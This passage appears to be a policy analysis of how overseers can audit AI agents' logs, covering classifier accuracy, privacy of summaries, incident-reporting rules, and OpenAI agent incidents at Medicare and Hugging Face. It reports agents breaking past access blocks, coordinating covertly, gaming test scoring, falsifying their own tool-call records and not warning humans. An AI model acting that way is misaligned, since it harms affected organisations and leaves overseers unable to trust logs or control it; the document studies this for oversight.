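Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal detector on 400 labelled samples. It scored an F1 of 0.998 out of 1 for deciding whether an agent had refused. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The model also chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. The results are excellent, but a single researcher supplied the correct answers, and the guide names two different models as the one tested. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise in the record, so a detector could do this well and still be poor at deciding whether a search of somebody's tax history was necessary.

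Other tests measure consistency. Pilditch and colleagues had a model label each of the 580 outputs from the main research agent five times. It gave the same answer all five times for about 82% of them, whether the labels described general research activities or the specific parts of this project. Its answers about why agents opened files were unanimous in 78% of the cases it labelled. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, and the researchers say that only a comparison with something like independent expert labels would show how often this one was right. Reviewers can still use disagreements among the model's answers to decide which labels to check first.

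Anthropic's Clio, an earlier system for studying how people use its Claude models, groups similar conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). It summarises conversations, converts the summaries into lists of numbers so that similar ones lie close together, groups them, and has a model name each group. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, it placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Spotting misconduct is harder than sorting chats by subject, but Clio also revealed a network of accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company removed the accounts after people had investigated them.

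Clio also helped Anthropic check its existing safety software. The company had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score for each group with how often the software had flagged conversations in that group. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, staff found that the safety software missed many translations of sexually explicit text. It also often wrongly flagged job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. An overseer's software could easily make the same mistake, since nearly every record it reads will be full of personal information.

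However, grouping hides rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot reliably find a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that a kind of behaviour is absent. If an official looks up his former wife once, that search will not form a group. An overseer would need to search separately for unusual single cases and check random samples of the records that its software classifies as harmless.

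A model can read short texts cheaply. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, reading a million similar records a day would cost less than $180,000 a year, while reading them by hand would take thousands of staff. Agent records can be much longer, and careful checks require repeated labelling. The model made 5,800 judgements about one run of the research agent, because it labelled each of the 580 outputs five times under each of two sets of definitions. Human time will probably remain the larger expense, because people must write the definitions, label the test cases and read the originals.

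### Summaries that protect the people in them

An overseer that searches other people's data also invades their privacy, even if the search is for their benefit. Summaries can reduce the intrusion, because a reviewer who learns that "an agent searched 340 staff records instead of 12" doesn't need the names. Clio prompted its model to leave private details out of both the individual and the group summaries, discarded small groups, and used a model to remove any group summary that still contained private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the results.

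Published summaries of conversations can easily leak personal details if no precautions are taken. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. He grouped the conversations and published summaries that quoted examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 leaked at least one. When he published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like a personal identifier, no planted strings leaked.

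The second result is less impressive than it sounds because Mehta's deletion rules covered strings that looked like the ones he had planted. They would not have removed a description such as "the only dentist in the village". The safeguards also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The threshold counted conversations instead of people, so an agency's 25 searches of one journalist's records could have formed a whole group.

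Differential privacy sets a provable limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding a controlled amount of randomness. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of conversations with AI models, using only keywords that several conversations share. This would suit an overseer's public reports, but it would be a poor way to look for breaches, because hiding the influence of any one conversation also hides a single improper search.

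Anthropic faced the same conflict when using Clio to find abuse. For this purpose, its staff switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. An overseer could restrict access in a similar way by having software read the full logs, giving reviewers summaries with codes in place of names, and revealing the names only to an inspector who records why they are needed.

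### Who controls the search

An agency that writes the queries can leave out searches that would expose misuse, without altering the logs. The overseer should therefore choose its own queries and keep some of them secret, as Vieth and Wetzling suggest for the filter tests. The overseer also needs to control the definitions. If the agency persuades it that "outside the authorisation" means outside the entire department's powers, a model could apply that definition perfectly and find no violations.

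The choice of model matters too. In the Transect study, the research agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the same model labelled its work. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. This bias may make little difference to a label such as "debugging", but it could matter more when the model judges whether an agent's search was justified. The overseer could use models from two developers and have people read the cases where the models disagree, though both models might still make the same mistake.

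The overseer would also have to decide where the model runs. Sending secret logs to an AI company would give another organisation a copy of them. Running a model on the overseer's own computers avoids this, but that model may be weaker than the newest commercial ones, which Dubois and colleagues recommend for following complicated definitions. The overseer should test the system again after every change of model. It should keep the instructions, inputs and answers so that another expert can examine a disputed finding without running the search again.

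The best way for an overseer to test its software would be to plant breaches and check whether the software detects them, much as Mehta's strings test whether summaries reveal too much. The overseer could add fictional taxpayers to the database and have trusted staff or agents search for them improperly, or put invented sessions into a copy of the log. Nobody running the software should know which cases are false, and the overseer must remove them before publishing any totals.

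Suppose the overseer plants 60 breaches and the software finds 54. The software missed 10%, but with a test this small the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If the software finds all of 300 planted breaches, the overseer can be 95% confident that it would miss no more than 1% of similar breaches. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of breach. Real offenders may disguise their searches better than an inspector can, so the overseer should base some test cases on past misconduct and ask outsiders to invent others.

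Planted cases could also test the overseer. If it claims to examine every notice, an agency or a parliamentary committee could send it a few improper ones and see whether anyone replies. The overseer's own staff also need watching, because some may be tempted to use a system that can search the records of 30 agencies to look up a neighbour. The overseer should log their searches and have someone else read a sample.

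## Notices after incidents and inquiries into agents' logs

The main alternative to notifying an overseer of every access is to send a notice only when something goes wrong, which would give the overseer far less to read. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its AI agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. One official could easily read that many notices. But nobody outside hears of an incident until the organisation has noticed it and decided it is serious enough to report.

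### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

The EU, California and New York all require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they define the incidents differently.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | In practice from 2 December 2027, with the high-risk rules |
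| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |
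| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The fixed deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred, so they do not start for a company that never looks for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than a careless competitor, and may look worse as a result.

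Under Article 73, a company can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, whereas the Act sets no deadline for acting on a notice about facial recognition.

The American definitions are narrow. In California, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could read thousands of people's tax records without authority and not meet any part of this definition.

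### How long the Medicare breach took to report

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

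The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
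| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |

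Detection took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, and reporting took at least the other 29. A notice duty could have shortened only the reporting delay. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. Neither deadline would have helped between June and August, when nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian Government knew that the portal was open to attack.

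Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that partial information was better than none. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. A legal duty that allowed incomplete first reports would remove that excuse for waiting.

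The Australian Government then took nine days to tell the offices that might have coordinated a response. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. The agency also had a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, and sending the notice there might have saved a day and a half. A law that names a recipient and requires it to keep someone on duty could shorten this delay too.

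Officials also had trouble deciding how much the breach mattered. Services Australia rated its impact as low, which was reasonable given the data involved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed that the portal was "non-sensitive", but called the breach "obviously unacceptable" because the agent had got round blocks that refused it access. An agent that breaks into a harmless website may be able to break into a sensitive one, so a reporting rule based only on damage would not address his concern.

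On the published facts, none of the four rules in the first table would clearly have required a notice about the Medicare incident, even if they had applied in Australia. Nobody was hurt, the disruption was slight, and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Australian Government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that the Government was already preparing AI laws for 2027.

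Detecting a breach requires somebody to search the logs, which is expensive at this scale. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident had prompted it to review billions of past agent runs. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on AI models to examine about 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, IPCO's annual budget would last about six weeks. If OpenAI had copied every agent's log to an outside body in June, that body would have held the evidence of the breach. To find it, the body would have needed either a similar budget or a simple rule, such as one that flagged unusual requests to government websites.

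Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Its staff searched their own logs afterwards to check OpenAI's account. Even a late notice was valuable to them because they then knew where to look.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the other incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In this case OpenAI had noticed warning signs but did not recognise how serious they were.

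OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store, which OpenAI had not intended. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents had disabled the store, staff found signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, repaired it, and resumed such tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the messages.

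Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, informed Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to detect its agents' role, then about a day to report it. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting at detection would have made no difference.

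A notice on 27 June or 5 July might have helped if an outside reader had asked why the test was still running. But no outsider was yet known to have been harmed, so a rule triggered by harm would not have required a notice. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is now writing internal rules for escalating cases, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Lawmakers could use similar triggers for notices to an outside body. These would produce more notices than a rule triggered by harm, many of them about trivial failures, but probably far fewer than a duty to report every tool call.

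METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations on what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep for investigators who ask for it. Separating the two is sensible because a first notice has to be short, but the cause may lie in logs that the company would otherwise delete.

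OpenAI has also expanded the software that monitors its agents' actions and written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. The alerts go to OpenAI's own employees, though copying the most severe ones to an overseer would take little extra work.

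### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August. The document is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

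The researchers received a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The message board had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the researchers pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset, as an overseer does when it relies on getting data on request.

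This arrangement nearly left them with a misleading sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked random messages from the board and tried to match each one to a transcript. They found few matches, and when OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, including some the researchers already had.

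The researchers then repeated their test with 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them, identified the likely agent behind another six, and failed to trace one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. With one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, but the test was still an easy and effective way to check a company's selection.

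Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all the material in six days. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, deceiving people or tampering with records. The model listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from one to five. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries. The researchers also read some of the original text.

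OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript. That is far more than Clio's cost per conversation, so chat logs are a poor guide for an overseer budgeting for agent logs. The researchers' time was still the bottleneck, as the analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages and the researchers did not have time to work through the results of several searches, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

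They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the software that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One search for agents that had tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. Companies therefore can't count on their agents to report one another.

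For anyone who relies on logs, the most worrying discovery was that some agents had falsified their own. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of a tool call did not match what the agent had done. The researchers found small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour entirely, and the search designed to find it missed some cases. A tamper-evident log would only have preserved the false entries, so the software that writes the log has to run where the agent can't interfere with it.

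The researchers were also cautious because their analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious software change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were using it to investigate copies of itself. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have recognised any.

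The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also lacked parts of many transcripts and messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their terms excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June.

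OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they said so. They also admitted that they had made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, or lawmakers to require it after sufficiently severe incidents. Investigators with such powers would not have to worry about whether the next company would invite them.

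### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but its argument is sound because OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the incident.

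Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

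Excluding customer data protects people's privacy but limits what METR can learn about access to personal data. If a tax office ran its agents on Anthropic's models, METR could study how similar agents behaved in Anthropic's tests, but not whether one of the tax office's agents had gone beyond its authorisation. The tax office's overseer would have to check that.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with four assessors, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors receive what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from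 rewards), including records of the agents' behaviour and of the alerts they set off. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Outside evaluators' right to publish has improved since the summer. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now can't veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an employee reveals that managers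 ignored an alert, Apollo may be unable to publish this unless it can also see the log.

All of this is still voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, although the two already run a business group together. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, though OpenAI did provide free computing.

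In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up. The numbers support him if their task is to read everything. At two minutes per entry, in a month they could read roughly one in 44,000 of the agent decisions that Anthropic's software checked in August. They could accomplish much more by testing that software. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors, after an earlier exercise in which METR looked for weaknesses in them.
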